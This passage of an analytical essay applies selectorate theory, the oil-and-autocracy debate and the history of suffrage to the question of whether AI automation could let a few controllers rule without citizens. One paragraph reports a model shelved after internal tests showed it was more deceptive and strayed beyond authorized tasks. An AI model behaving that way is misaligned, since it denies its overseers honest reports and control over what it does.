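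The two scores can also contradict each other. A civilian monarchy with no legislature scores 0.25 for W and 0 for S, which makes its winning coalition larger than the group it is drawn from. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, found that W exceeded S in 1,513 of the 12,459 observations behind the 2003 book. The theorists adjusted their formula for W/S to handle scores of zero, but about 2,000 observations still had a ratio above 1, which should be impossible. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* criticizes the adjustment for having no theoretical justification and treats measuring W and S in autocracies as a separate problem. Ryan Kennedy published a more general critique of the indicators in 2009.

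Bormann and colleagues propose a measure based on ethnic groups. They define S as the share of the population that does not belong to a group facing political discrimination, and W as the share that belongs to groups represented in the executive. Suppose one group makes up 40% of the population and holds all the cabinet posts, a second makes up 35% and has no posts, and a third makes up 25% and faces political discrimination. Then W is 0.40 and S is 0.75. This measure uses real population shares and never makes W larger than S. But it counts every member of the first group as a supporter the leader needs, even if she could rule with the help of a few hundred of them. Bormann and colleagues acknowledge that it also assumes ethnicity is important in a country's politics.

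In their 2022 study of institutional change, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith switched to an index based on V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate countries' institutions. The index averages measures of the election authority's independence, opposition parties' independence, the barriers to forming or joining a party, and how far succession is confined to a family, the army or a ruling party. It has thousands of possible values instead of five, so it can register much smaller changes. It still measures how open a country's institutions are, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that the leader needs the support of 40% of the population.

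All these measures would presumably miss the differences that matter most among AI controllers. In the earlier example, a ruler who needed the support of 250 of the 500 controllers instead of 200 provided about 70% more public goods. No index based on elections, parties or ethnic groups would detect that change. An automated state with competing parties and regular elections could score 1 while its ruler depended on 200 people, at least until she lost an election and stayed in office.

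### Whether W is another name for democracy

The 2003 book tested the theory on many outcomes, from literacy to corruption, and W seemed to predict nearly all of them. Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that many of these results came from a statistical mistake.

Countries with a high W also tend to be democratic and rich. If their residents live longer, the reason could be any of the three. An ordinary regression attributes to each factor only the differences that the others cannot explain. The theorists instead removed from their measures of democracy and income everything that W and S could predict, and used what was left as controls. This attributed to W all of its overlap with the other two factors. Clarke and Stone prove that the resulting estimate for W is the same as if democracy had been left out altogether, an error known as omitted-variable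 bias.

The estimates for national savings show how large the error can be. Originally, moving from the lowest W to the highest was estimated to raise savings by 12.6 points. The overlap with income had added 23.0 points to that figure, and the overlap with democracy had subtracted 7.8. Without these two errors, the estimate is −2.6 points, which is not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Original effect of moving from lowest to highest W | Corrected effect |
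|---|---|---|
| Government spending | +2.3 | −4.5 |
| Savings | +12.6 | −2.6 |
| Life expectancy | +13.5 years | less than 3.4 years |

Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 results from the book's two central chapters and found that 28 were no longer significant and five were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of W in 64 cases. But for a few outcomes, including trade, investment and the number of doctors, W had a larger effect than the book had reported. When Clarke and Stone used a measure of W/S from the political scientist G. Bingham Powell, two results supported the theory, ten contradicted it and 17 were inconclusive.

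Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests without the faulty technique, controlling only for the elements of democracy that their measure of W leaves out. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. It explained more of the variation than those other elements did for 25 of the 31.

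Much of the disagreement is about what to hold constant. Clarke and Stone control for a country's overall democracy score, which is partly built from the same Polity items as W. A theorist can object that this removes part of what is being studied. Clarke and Stone can reply that the theorists promised to show an effect of W beyond that of democracy, and that the two measures, though correlated at 0.8, differ enough to be separated statistically. Neither side disputes that countries with open and competitive politics generally provide more public goods. It is unclear how much of this comes from the number of supporters a leader needs and how much from other features of democracy, such as habits and attitudes.

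If leaders provide public goods because they need many supporters, that incentive would disappear in an automated state once a few hundred controllers were enough to keep them in power. If the benefits depend largely on habits and attitudes, some might outlast the change, though nobody knows for how long. The data cannot settle which explanation is right because the size of the winning coalition (W) and democracy have usually risen and fallen together, whereas automation could change one without the other.

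The loyalty norm has even less support from these tests. Clarke and Stone found that W and W/S were correlated at 0.99, so a test of one is practically a test of the other. The separate estimates for S don't fit the theory well. A larger selectorate should let a leader spend less, but countries with elected legislatures spent about three or four points more in both the original and the corrected results. Perhaps legislatures raise spending for reasons unrelated to the size of the selectorate. In any case, the index for S records only how a country fills its legislature, which is a poor guide to how easily a leader could replace her supporters.

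Even a solid link between W and the number of schools or hospitals would not show who could use them. Arena and Nicoletti's objection that large coalitions may favor club goods is hard to check with national totals, because those totals include hospital beds that only party members can use.

*Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) examines another difficult case for the theory, the developmental states of East Asia. Park Chung-hee, who seized power in South Korea in 1961 and ruled until 1979, relied on a much smaller coalition than a democratic leader would have needed. Yet his government rapidly built up schools and export industries. One possible reason is that industrialization required skilled workers. If so, his record is a poor guide to how a ruler with an equally small coalition would govern if machines did the work.

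### Oil, aid and rising protest

The 2009 model of revolt makes a more specific prediction that is also more relevant to automation. It predicts that when the threat of revolt grows, leaders who need few supporters and have plenty of free resources will restrict political freedoms, while leaders with large coalitions will not.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this with data on freedoms in 108 countries between 1972 and 1994, and on changes in W in 134 countries between 1962 and 1999. They treated the threat as rising if a country had more demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions than five years earlier. They then looked at how freedoms and institutions had changed five years later.

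Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's index of freedoms combines a civil liberties score, the number of radios per person, the number of general strikes, and whether the government reported its tax revenue. General strikes also count in their measure of threat, so the two measures partly overlap. But the results were similar when they used the civil liberties score alone.

Oil exports or foreign aid worth 10% of GDP were associated with a drop in freedoms of about a fifth of a standard deviation where the threat was rising and W was at its lowest. Where W was at its highest, oil and aid made no significant difference. The results for institutions were weaker. In countries with fairly small coalitions, oil exports worth 10% of GDP were associated with a W about 0.02 lower. Since the index moves in steps of 0.25, this is roughly equivalent to one country in twelve dropping by a single step.

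The results support the link between oil and repression better than they support the role of revolt. According to the model, free resources should not affect freedoms when there is no credible threat. Yet oil was associated with a significant loss of freedoms both where protest was rising and where it was falling, and the estimate was slightly larger where it was falling. Oil and aid together had no significant effect where protest was falling, but only because the effect of aid was close to zero. One possible explanation is that a ruler may still fear revolt when protest is falling, for example if the country had forty riots five years ago and has thirty now. Another is that oil-rich rulers restrict freedoms whether or not they fear a revolt, perhaps because free speech brings them so little revenue.

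Under a rising threat, aid was associated with democratization in countries where W, the size of the winning coalition, was already above about 0.3. In countries with smaller coalitions, it was associated with a move away from democracy, though this result was not significant in the main test. These mixed results may be partly because donors can attach conditions to aid. An AI controller's income would not come from a donor who could impose such conditions.

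### How free revenue protects leaders

In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied what made individual leaders, rather than countries, more likely to lose office. The risk of removal was less than a sixth as high after five years as after one month for leaders with the smallest coalitions, but only 4% lower for those with the largest. The theory predicts this pattern because supporters become more loyal once they know the leader will keep them. Leaders also lasted longer where the selectorate was larger, which is better evidence for the loyalty norm than the spending data.

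Free resources helped only leaders with small coalitions. An extra 10% of GDP in non-tax revenue cut these leaders' risk of removal by about half, and the same amount of oil cut it by about a fifth. The estimates became statistically insignificant when the model included oil and aid together. Non-tax revenue was also only weakly correlated with oil or aid, so "free resources" may cover several kinds of income with different effects.

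A rise in mass protest increased the risk to small-coalition leaders by 20–30% in most versions of the test but made no difference to large-coalition leaders. Protest is hard to study, though, because a careful ruler tries to prevent it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore looked at earthquakes, which no ruler can foresee. A serious earthquake raised protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation in countries with the smallest coalitions and had no effect in those with the largest. A step toward a freer press, such as from "not free" to "partially free", had a slightly larger effect than an earthquake.

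This is some of the best evidence for the mechanism in the 2009 model. It suggests that autocrats who censor the press have a practical reason to do so.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith then estimated how protest affected W over the next three years. In small-coalition countries, a rise in protest was followed by a larger W if the country had no oil and a smaller W if it had enough. Their estimates imply that in countries with the smallest coalitions, the effect reverses when net oil exports reach about 6% of GDP, although they do not report this figure themselves. Several African countries illustrate the difference. Benin and Zambia democratized after international lenders withdrew their support during a crisis, while the governments of Cameroon and Ivory Coast survived without reform because France kept funding them.

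### The dispute over oil and autocracy

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that oil-rich autocracies might have been autocratic anyway, and that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark does not show what Saudi Arabia would have been like without oil. They instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and compared each country's politics before and after it came to rely on oil or minerals. They found no general tendency for resource income to make countries more authoritarian, and in some tests it was associated with more democracy.

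Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that analyzing the whole period together hides a break in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had taken much of the oil profits in many countries. Governments then nationalized the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered democratization only after this change.

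The reply fits the theory well, since oil can free a ruler from her taxpayers only if she gets the money. It also makes the studies by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith more credible, because most of their data come from the period when governments received oil money. One version of their test of institutional change compared each country only with itself, as Haber and Menaldo recommend, and found the same general pattern. The tests of freedoms and of W in 2009 are more vulnerable to the objection, although they account for each country's starting point.

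The dispute suggests that in an automated economy, it matters who collects the income from the machines. If foreign companies own the AI systems and keep the profits, a ruler might still depend on taxing her residents' work, as many rulers of oil-producing countries did before nationalization. She would become independent of her residents only once she could tax or seize the machines' output.

Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, whose work Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite, found that higher oil revenues, reserves and prices all reduced press freedom in non-democracies but had little effect in democracies. Most governments cannot control oil prices, so the price result makes it harder to argue that censorship led to higher oil revenues rather than the reverse.

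### Coups, revolts and the size of W

In their 2022 study, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith examined whether rulers respond more to the danger of a revolt or a coup, without including free resources. They first estimated the risk of each in about 160 countries, using the leader's health and time in office, recent protest, the state of the economy, and W. They then checked whether W rose or fell over the following three years.

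A high risk of revolution was followed by a larger W, and a high risk of a coup by a smaller one. In the simplest version of the test, a rise of ten percentage points in the estimated risk of revolution was associated with an increase in W of about 0.014, and the same rise in the risk of a coup with a decrease of about 0.039. The increases occurred mainly in countries that started with small or medium coalitions, and the decreases mainly in those that started with medium ones. W changed very little in countries that started with the largest coalitions.

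The estimated risks also predicted the direction of change better than the events themselves. Actual revolutions had no consistent effect on W, since some led to democracy and others to a new dictatorship. Coups seemed to reduce W in the simpler tests, but this effect disappeared when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith allowed it to vary with the coalition's initial size.

These estimates suggest that coalitions would be smaller if automated force removed the risk of revolution but not the risk of coups. If a country's risk of revolution fell from 15% to zero, the simplest estimate implies that W would be about 0.02 lower after three years than it would otherwise have been. This is an extrapolation from the study, and the effect is small, but its direction matches the prediction of the combined model of coups and revolts.

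The evidence is weaker than the neat pattern suggests, because the first step predicts revolutions and coups poorly. The factors that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used account for about 6% of the variation in revolutions and 3% of the variation in coups, apart from lasting differences between countries. They argue that the theory predicts this poor fit, since rulers who see a threat coming will act to prevent it. They may be right, but this makes the theory difficult to refute, because both accurate and inaccurate forecasts would count in its favor.

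The reasoning may also be circular, because W helps predict the threats, which then help predict changes in W. The study controls for the initial value of W, and it uses leaders' illnesses partly because no ruler chooses to be ill. But illness does not completely isolate the effect of threats, because a dying ruler differs from a healthy one in other ways, such as having less energy to resist reform.

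### No state without workers and soldiers

All the countries in these studies needed people to work and fight for them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith define free resources as revenue that requires "few labor inputs by the citizens", so even this revenue takes some labor. Oil states need drillers, engineers, accountants and dockworkers. Some Gulf monarchies rely largely on foreign labor and may be the closest existing approximation to an economy that can do without its citizens. But foreign workers can strike or go home, and a monarchy still needs soldiers who will obey.

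The increases in free resources that the tests examine are small compared with what full automation would bring. A typical estimate is for a rise of 10% of GDP. If the 2010 estimate for oil stayed linear up to 90%, W would fall by about 0.13 over three years in a country with the smallest possible coalition, which is meaningless because that country's score is already zero. For a country slightly above the bottom, the fall would be about half a step on the index. Nobody has data to check whether the effect stays linear that far.

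Most of the political effect of automation could come at the very end, when the last people are replaced, and statistics from countries that have never approached that point would not show it. Suppose a ruler replaces 90% of her soldiers with machines. If the remaining 10% can still switch the machines off, she has to keep them content and is not much freer than before. Once she replaces them too, she no longer needs any soldier's loyalty.

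The most encouraging finding for residents is that free resources did little harm where W was already large. Norway has collected enormous oil revenue since the 1970s, and its voters have kept their say. This agrees with the 2009 model and with the argument that residents could keep an effective vote more easily than gain one. But no Norwegian government has had machines that would keep collecting the revenue and guarding the parliament if it lost an election and refused to leave.

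## What the history of the vote shows about elite rivalry

Norwegians gained the vote long before their country found oil. Like most Europeans, they did so between the early nineteenth century and the years after the First World War, when small electorates repeatedly extended the franchise to people who lacked it.

If elites extended the vote because they feared revolt, reforms should follow unrest and benefit people who could have carried out a revolution. If they extended it to beat rivals within the elite, reforms should follow close contests and benefit people whose votes one party expected to win. Automated police would weaken the fear of revolt but might leave the rivalry intact, so the most useful cases are those in which the people who gained the vote could not have won it by force.

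### Revolutions abroad and votes at home

In *Conquered or Granted?*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski found evidence of both motives. He collected suffrage rules from around the world going back to the beginning of representative government, but records of unrest are much thinner. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) point out that his tests of revolutionary threat mostly compare threat and reform without controlling for other causes, and that they use data on riots and strikes from after the First World War. By then most men in Western Europe could already vote.

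In *Conquered or Granted?*, Przeworski also checked whether governments extended the vote because they needed soldiers. The size of a country's army never made a difference. Neither did the army's growth over the following year, which should have picked up governments that extended the vote to prepare for war.

Because fear is hard to measure, Aidt and Jensen counted revolutions in other European countries, starting in 1820. These revolutions could encourage rebels at home and frighten rulers. In March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark could follow the upheavals moving toward Copenhagen almost day by day. He promised the crowd outside his palace reforms, including wider suffrage.

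In 12 Western European countries between 1820 and 1938, one extra revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75%. If a country had a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year, an extra revolution would raise it to about 7%. The effect was stronger in countries close to the revolution and weaker in countries with more unequal incomes.

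Aidt and Jensen expected inequality to have this effect because the rich in an unequal country have more to lose from democracy, which makes repression more attractive to them. By the same reasoning, unrest would be less likely to win residents the vote in an automated state where nearly all income went to the AI controllers.

Aidt and Jensen concede that their results may not separate fear from rivalry. Reformers in a divided elite could use a revolution abroad to warn their opponents that only reform would prevent one at home, or even threaten to encourage one. To check this, Aidt and Jensen added suffrage reforms in other countries to their analysis, since these should also have helped reformers. Reforms abroad had no effect on how many men could vote, and Aidt and Jensen count this against the rivalry explanation. But reforms abroad did affect when countries acted. Aidt and Jensen count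 this in favor of the fear theory, since a reform in a neighboring country may be a sign that its rulers were frightened. The effect on timing could equally mean that reformers were copying each other's successes.

### The Reform Act of 1832

Britain's first great reform shows how fear and rivalry could combine to extend the vote. Before 1832, at most 3% of the English population could vote. Many constituencies were decayed medieval towns where a rich patron chose the member of Parliament (MP), while most of the big industrial cities had no MP at all. The two main factions in Parliament, the Whigs and the Tories, both consisted largely of landowners, businessmen, lawyers and officers. The Whig leaders had long wanted to give votes to respectable property owners and seats to the industrial cities. They believed in these changes and also expected the new voters to support them. The Tory leaders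 opposed any reform.

In August 1830, farm laborers in Kent began the Swing riots, named after Captain Swing, a mythical avenger whose name appeared on threatening letters. The laborers were poor, and mechanization was making their situation worse. They burned haystacks, extorted money and smashed threshing machines. The riots spread across southern and eastern England and peaked in November, between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform. The Whig government's reform bill had passed a vote in the House of Commons by only 302 to 301, and Earl Grey, the prime minister, wanted a bigger majority.

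Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the share of the constituency's seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. On average, that share rose from 43% to 57% between the two elections, and by the simplest estimate, the riots account for about five of those 14 points.

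Riots might have been more common in places that were turning toward reform anyway, so Aidt and Franck also predicted the number of riots in each constituency from its walking time from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots started before spreading along the roads. This method and a comparison of similar constituencies produced effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole rise. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before they peaked. Riots more than 50 kilometers away had no clear effect, which suggests that voters reacted to what they saw for themselves.

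Fear clearly moved these voters, but the Whig government sent troops against the rioters, with the Tories' tacit support, and farm laborers still had no vote after 1832. The act gave the vote to town householders with property worth at least £10 a year and to county tenants who paid at least £50 in rent. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. Grey described himself as "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The riots had helped one elite party, the Whigs, defeat another, and the Whigs gave the vote to the people they had already wanted to enfranchise.

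MPs seem to have voted as they did for different reasons. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied the reform vote, which the government won by a majority of one. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Some MPs acted out of self-interest, especially those whose counties would gain seats. Violence in towns had some influence on MPs, but violence in the countryside had none.

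The bill still had to pass the House of Lords, which rejected it in the autumn of 1831. After months of negotiation Grey offered to resign, and unrest broke out in the industrial towns. King William IV then promised to create as many new lords as the bill needed. The Tory lords gave way because they did not want to lose their majority for good. The king's promise was enough because they could not add lords of their own to match his. In the earlier example of seven AI controllers, the ruling four could match any new members that the other three brought in. This suggests that residents of an automated state would have a better chance if someone outside the ruling faction could add controllers.

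### The Reform Act of 1867

Nearly all working men had no vote until the 1860s, when two parties competed over how many of them should get one. The Liberals, the Whigs' successors, had won a majority of about 80 seats in 1865. The next year William Gladstone presented their government's modest bill in the Commons, which would have lowered the property qualification for town voters from £10 to £7. Some Liberals thought this went too far and joined the Conservatives to defeat the government by 11 votes. The Liberal ministers resigned, and the Earl of Derby formed a Conservative government, with Benjamin Disraeli as its leader in the Commons.

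The new government had a minority of the seats and could survive only while the Liberals were divided. In March 1867 Disraeli introduced a reform bill of his own. It offered the vote to every male householder in the towns, which sounded far more generous than Gladstone's £7 threshold. But a voter had to have lived in his home for two years and to pay his local property taxes, called rates, in person. The rates condition excluded several hundred thousand tenants whose landlords paid the rates and added them to the rent. The bill would also give some wealthier men a second vote. Despite these safeguards, three cabinet ministers resigned in protest.

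Disraeli then gave up one safeguard after another. He dropped the second votes. The Commons cut the residence requirement to one year and gave the vote to lodgers who paid at least £10 a year. On May 17, without consulting the cabinet, Disraeli accepted an amendment from Grosvenor Hodgkinson, a little-known Liberal, that made tenants responsible for their own rates and so qualified them to vote. In April he had defeated an amendment from Gladstone on the same issue by 21 votes, with the help of radical Liberals who hoped to get more from him than from their own leader.

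The act added about a million voters, more than twice as many as the Liberal bill would have. According to figures cited in *Conquered or Granted?*, the share of people who could vote rose from 4.8% in 1865 to 8.8% in 1868.

Historians disagree about how much of this was due to public protest. In July 1866, the government closed Hyde Park in London to a meeting of the Reform League, which wanted votes for all men. The crowd broke down the railings and clashed with police over several days. On May 6, 1867, the League met in the park again despite a ban. The authorities had police and troops ready but did not use them, and the home secretary resigned. Disraeli accepted Hodgkinson's amendment 11 days after the meeting. The historian Royden Harrison argued in 1965 that popular agitation had forced the government to go further. Two years later, Maurice Cowling argued that the act came mainly from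 politicians maneuvering for office.

Disraeli gave both reasons himself. He told a colleague that accepting the amendment would "destroy the present agitation and extinguish Gladstone and Co."

The kind of test that works for 1831 would not settle the question for the 1860s. Aidt and Franck point out that the Swing riots had no clear connection with the campaign for reform, whereas organized groups encouraged the protests of the 1860s to influence the government. The later protests were therefore part of the contest that historians are trying to explain.

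Party advantage seems to explain the details better than unrest does. Disraeli had offered household suffrage and begun to drop the safeguards before the second Hyde Park meeting in May. If he had wanted only calm, he could have come to terms with Gladstone in April. But unrest may explain why neither party thought it could leave reform alone, and the May meeting may have made Disraeli readier to accept Hodgkinson's amendment.

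Lizzeri and Persico attribute Britain's reforms to the elite's own demand for public goods, and cite the rise in public health spending after the vote expanded. Przeworski is wary of such evidence because relying on it means assuming that whatever followed a reform resulted from it. The rise in spending also cannot show what MPs expected when they voted on the reforms.

The Conservatives gained little at first. They lost the 1868 election by more than a hundred seats because the new voters did not feel obliged to support the party that had enfranchised them. This resembles the case in which rival factions promise away everything they would gain by winning, except that the parties were offering the vote itself and had little to lose. The defeated Conservatives lost their ministries but kept their property and their chance to compete again, and they won a majority in 1874.

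### Votes for women

During the 1867 debates, the philosopher and MP John Stuart Mill proposed replacing the word "man" in the bill with "person". Only 73 MPs voted with him, and neither party took up the idea.

Women's suffrage is the best historical test of whether elite rivalry can extend the vote without a threat of revolt. Teele (2020) observes in *Women & the Vote* that women did not take up arms against the state and had to win the vote through elections and legislatures. Acemoglu and Robinson exclude women from their model of franchise extension because they expect women's votes to have little effect on redistribution from rich to poor.

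Teele divides the countries that gave women the vote into four groups. About 44% did so gradually, after some men had gained the vote. In another 28%, a colonial power or conqueror imposed the reform. About 15% enfranchised men and women together from the start, and 14% followed a mixed path, often after a dictatorship had ended. Her argument about party competition applies only to the gradual cases.

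She argues that these reforms needed both an insecure party that expected to gain from women's votes and a strong suffrage movement. The movement gave politicians an idea of how women might vote and an organization that could help turn them out. This would explain sudden changes of mind. Quebec's Liberals, for example, began to support women's suffrage around 1939 because they hoped it would help them win an election.

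Elite rivalry would also explain why conservatives sometimes supported women's suffrage. In Chile, they expected Catholic women to vote for them. Canada's Conservatives thought women's suffrage was coming anyway and wanted the credit. In the 32 countries for which Teele compares the parties in power, reform happened about equally often under leaders of the left, center and right. That weakens the idea that conservative beliefs were the main obstacle, but it does not prove that parties were calculating votes, because the pattern would look much the same if neither ideology nor party interest mattered.

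Better evidence comes from the terms on which parties gave women the vote. Norway's first national reform, in 1907, gave it only to women with property. Britain's 1918 act favored older and wealthier women. Teele explains that conservative parties often agreed to reform only if the new voters were likely to support them. Rival AI controllers might be just as selective, giving a say only to residents of one region or religion.

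Close competition can also prevent reform if a party with a veto expects to lose from the reform. Between the world wars, anticlerical senators in France repeatedly blocked women's suffrage, partly because they expected women to vote as the Catholic Church advised. In Switzerland, women's suffrage needed the approval of male voters in a referendum. They rejected it in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971, 123 years after Swiss men had won a lasting right to vote. Lizzeri and Persico's argument that a referendum makes reform easier holds only when most existing voters want the reform.

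How much the suffrage movements contributed is uncertain. Teele acknowledges that no good data exist for comparing their size across countries over time, and a few countries, such as Turkey, enfranchised women without a massive local campaign.

Women may also have benefited indirectly from threats posed by men. *War, revolution, and the expansion of women's political representation* argues that women's political rights have often expanded faster during wars and revolutions. The British act of 1918 also gave the vote to nearly all men. Aidt and Jensen cite the political scientist Kurt Weyland, who attributes that reform partly to fear of Bolshevism. Some women may therefore have gained from a concession meant mainly for workers and returning soldiers.

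Women had some economic power because they worked on farms, in factories and in other people's homes, and their unpaid work kept households running. But parties competing for their votes did not need to know how much each woman produced, since every ballot counted equally.

Women also had the advantage of close family ties to the men who could vote, as their mothers, wives, sisters and daughters. If a few hundred people controlled an automated state and lived apart from everyone else, they might have few such ties to the residents they excluded.

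### Which conditions the cases support

The three cases differ most in the kind of power that the newcomers had besides their votes.

| Case | What the newcomers offered | Binding count of votes beforehand | Economic or military weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832: men with moderate property | Likely support for the Whigs | Yes, for the Commons, but the Lords and king could block a law | Property and trade, while laborers supplied the violence |
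| 1867: working men in towns | Votes that both parties hoped to win | Yes | Industrial labor and large protests |
| Women, where reform was gradual | Votes that one party expected to win | Usually, among men | Paid and unpaid work, but no armed threat |

The history of the vote most clearly supports the condition that outsiders' choices must affect who wins. Parties competed for new voters because they expected officials to count the ballots and losers to accept the result. But these cases cannot prove that a binding count is necessary, because all of them started with one. Teele's gradual path, by definition, includes only countries where some men could already vote.

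A close contest helped extend the vote in all three cases, though in different ways. In 1831 one vote separated the two sides. In 1867 the Liberals had plenty of seats but could not act together. A faction of AI controllers might likewise have enough members to look secure but still need outsiders because it is divided.

The 1867 reform complicates the condition that no other ally would accept less. Disraeli did find allies who asked for less, the radical Liberal MPs, but they wanted votes for working men more than favors for themselves. In the example of seven controllers, if a defector demanded a vote for residents instead of a larger share of the prize, meeting his demand would bring them into the selectorate. An insider who cares about outsiders can therefore gain more for them than they could by bargaining for themselves.

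Promises have been less reliable than British history suggests. Aidt and Jensen record suffrage reforms in 22 European countries between 1820 and 1938, and by their count 13 later restricted the vote or lost it in practice, often under a dictatorship. The 13 were five of the 12 Western European countries and eight of the other ten. Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that nobody can take the vote back was therefore often wrong, even when rulers needed the help of soldiers and officials to do so.

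The cases also support the condition that admitting new voters must harm a party less than defeat would. Parties limited the harm by choosing whom to admit, as the Whigs did in 1832 and conservative parties did with women. The Conservatives gambled on reform in 1867 even though defeat would have meant little more than another spell in opposition, which suggests that parties may extend the vote without fearing a purge if the contest is fairly safe for both sides.

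Women's suffrage shows that people outside the selectorate can gain a say without threatening revolt if votes already matter, but it is not evidence that votes would still matter if rulers no longer needed anyone's work or obedience.

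## What writers on AI have argued about who remains essential

Rulers in late 2026 still depend on millions of people, although AI is improving fast. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own) on real freelance projects. The best agent then matched or beat a human professional on 2.5% of the projects. The American AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

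The effect on jobs has been smaller so far. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios (November 2026) reported an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. AI is only one possible cause, and the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023. About 1.3 million Americans serve on active military duty, and human officials run the elections that decide who commands them. In *Tearing at the Seams*, Von Knebel (2026) expects drones to make governments less reliant on soldiers but not to replace soldiers entirely in the near term.

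Full automation would also require systems that obey. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A ruler could not safely put such a system in charge of policing.

### Loyal machines in place of supporters

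MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite *The Logic of Political Survival* on dictators' dependence on supporters, and argue that drones and robots that always followed orders would let a leader rely on a much smaller coalition. Her regime might also last a very long time, because she could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep restocking her workforce from it.

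MacAskill and Moorhouse use the theory's idea of a winning coalition (W) but not its idea of a selectorate (S). Their argument therefore leaves out the loyalty norm, under which a leader could also pay less to keep any supporters whom AI could replace.

Forethought argues, similarly but in more general terms, that strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing if AI could do the strikers' work, and that the leader of a successful coup could then replace even his closest allies. MacAskill and Moorhouse both work at Forethought, so the two papers are not independent support for the argument.

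A supporter who knows the ruler will soon replace him, however loyal he is, has no future income to protect, so he will back whoever pays more today. The survival condition from the 2002 model then implies that she has to spend her entire revenue to hold his support, whereas she keeps 96.7% of it in the example with 200 of 500 AI controllers. She would therefore want to hide her plans until the replacements were ready, much as Saddam Hussein hid his purge. Controllers who found out would have a selfish reason to protect outsiders' votes, because they would soon be outsiders themselves.

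In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho reaches similar conclusions without using selectorate theory. He presents his scenario as an unlikely worst case. Like Acemoglu and Robinson, he argues that European elites shared wealth and power to prevent unrest, which could also have stopped their factories. He adds that they paid for schools and hospitals because they needed skilled, healthy workers, a reason that would disappear if AI and robots did the work.

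Elites might not even need customers. Today a family that owns a car factory has to sell cars to pay for food, clothing and household help, and the state can tax these transactions. Carvalho imagines the family converting the factory to make robots that farm its land and clean its house. The family would then have no sales for the state to tax.

Carvalho thinks that citizens may have to rely on competition between elite factions, or on one sympathetic faction, to limit the power of AI companies. But he warns that AI could unite the elite. Some scholars regard elections mainly as a way for elite factions to share power, and a united elite would no longer need elections for that.

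He proposes choosing some legislators by lottery from the whole population. A lottery would at least prevent a ruler from choosing them herself, as she could with the 200 people who had to approve the use of armed robots in the earlier example. But selectorate theory implies that a few hundred legislators would be cheap to buy with private goods, whoever they were. The people who control the AI could also ignore the lottery if they were able to ignore an election.

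Von Knebel reviews research on why elites shared power and finds three main explanations. Economic growth and greater equality made redistribution less threatening, wars required large citizen armies, and industry required educated workers. Automation would remove much of the need for soldiers and workers, and could also increase inequality. Democracies might also lose some of the strengths that have helped them survive. They have handled information better than centralized dictatorships such as the Soviet Union, but von Knebel considers this advantage the most likely to vanish, because AI could process a whole country's data in one place.

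The historical evidence on armies is mixed. Von Knebel cites research linking suffrage laws to major wars, but Przeworski found that the size of a country's army made no difference. Von Knebel also suggests that elites might still have a reason to appease the public if autonomous weapons became widely available to people outside government.

### Elites who would also lose

If power ended up with a handful of people, most of today's elites would lose it too, so they would have a reason to resist. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's paper on coups, discussed this objection in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She agrees that almost everyone would be worse off, including some current elites and people at AI companies that are not in the lead, but she doubts they would manage to stop it. AI could make it harder to notice what was happening, and powerful people would have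 a lot to gain by pressing ahead.

A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose 500 AI controllers have one unit of income each, and a struggle for power would leave five of them with 100 each and the rest with nothing. If they value money by its square root, as in the earlier examples, a controller needs at least a 10% chance of being among the five to prefer the struggle. At most 50 of the 500 can have a chance that high, so at least 450 should oppose the struggle. But far more than 50 may believe they would win, and the opponents would have to trust each other enough to act together.

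MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could enforce agreements indefinitely, even after both sides came to regret them. Hadshar worries that a few great powers might use such agreements to divide the world's resources permanently. Factions within one country could divide its resources the same way, and they would then be protected without having to give residents a vote.

Hadshar also sees a more hopeful possibility. Most people still have a little power, and AI tools could help them coordinate faster than ever before, but they would have to do so before automation removed most of their bargaining power.

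### Owners who need customers

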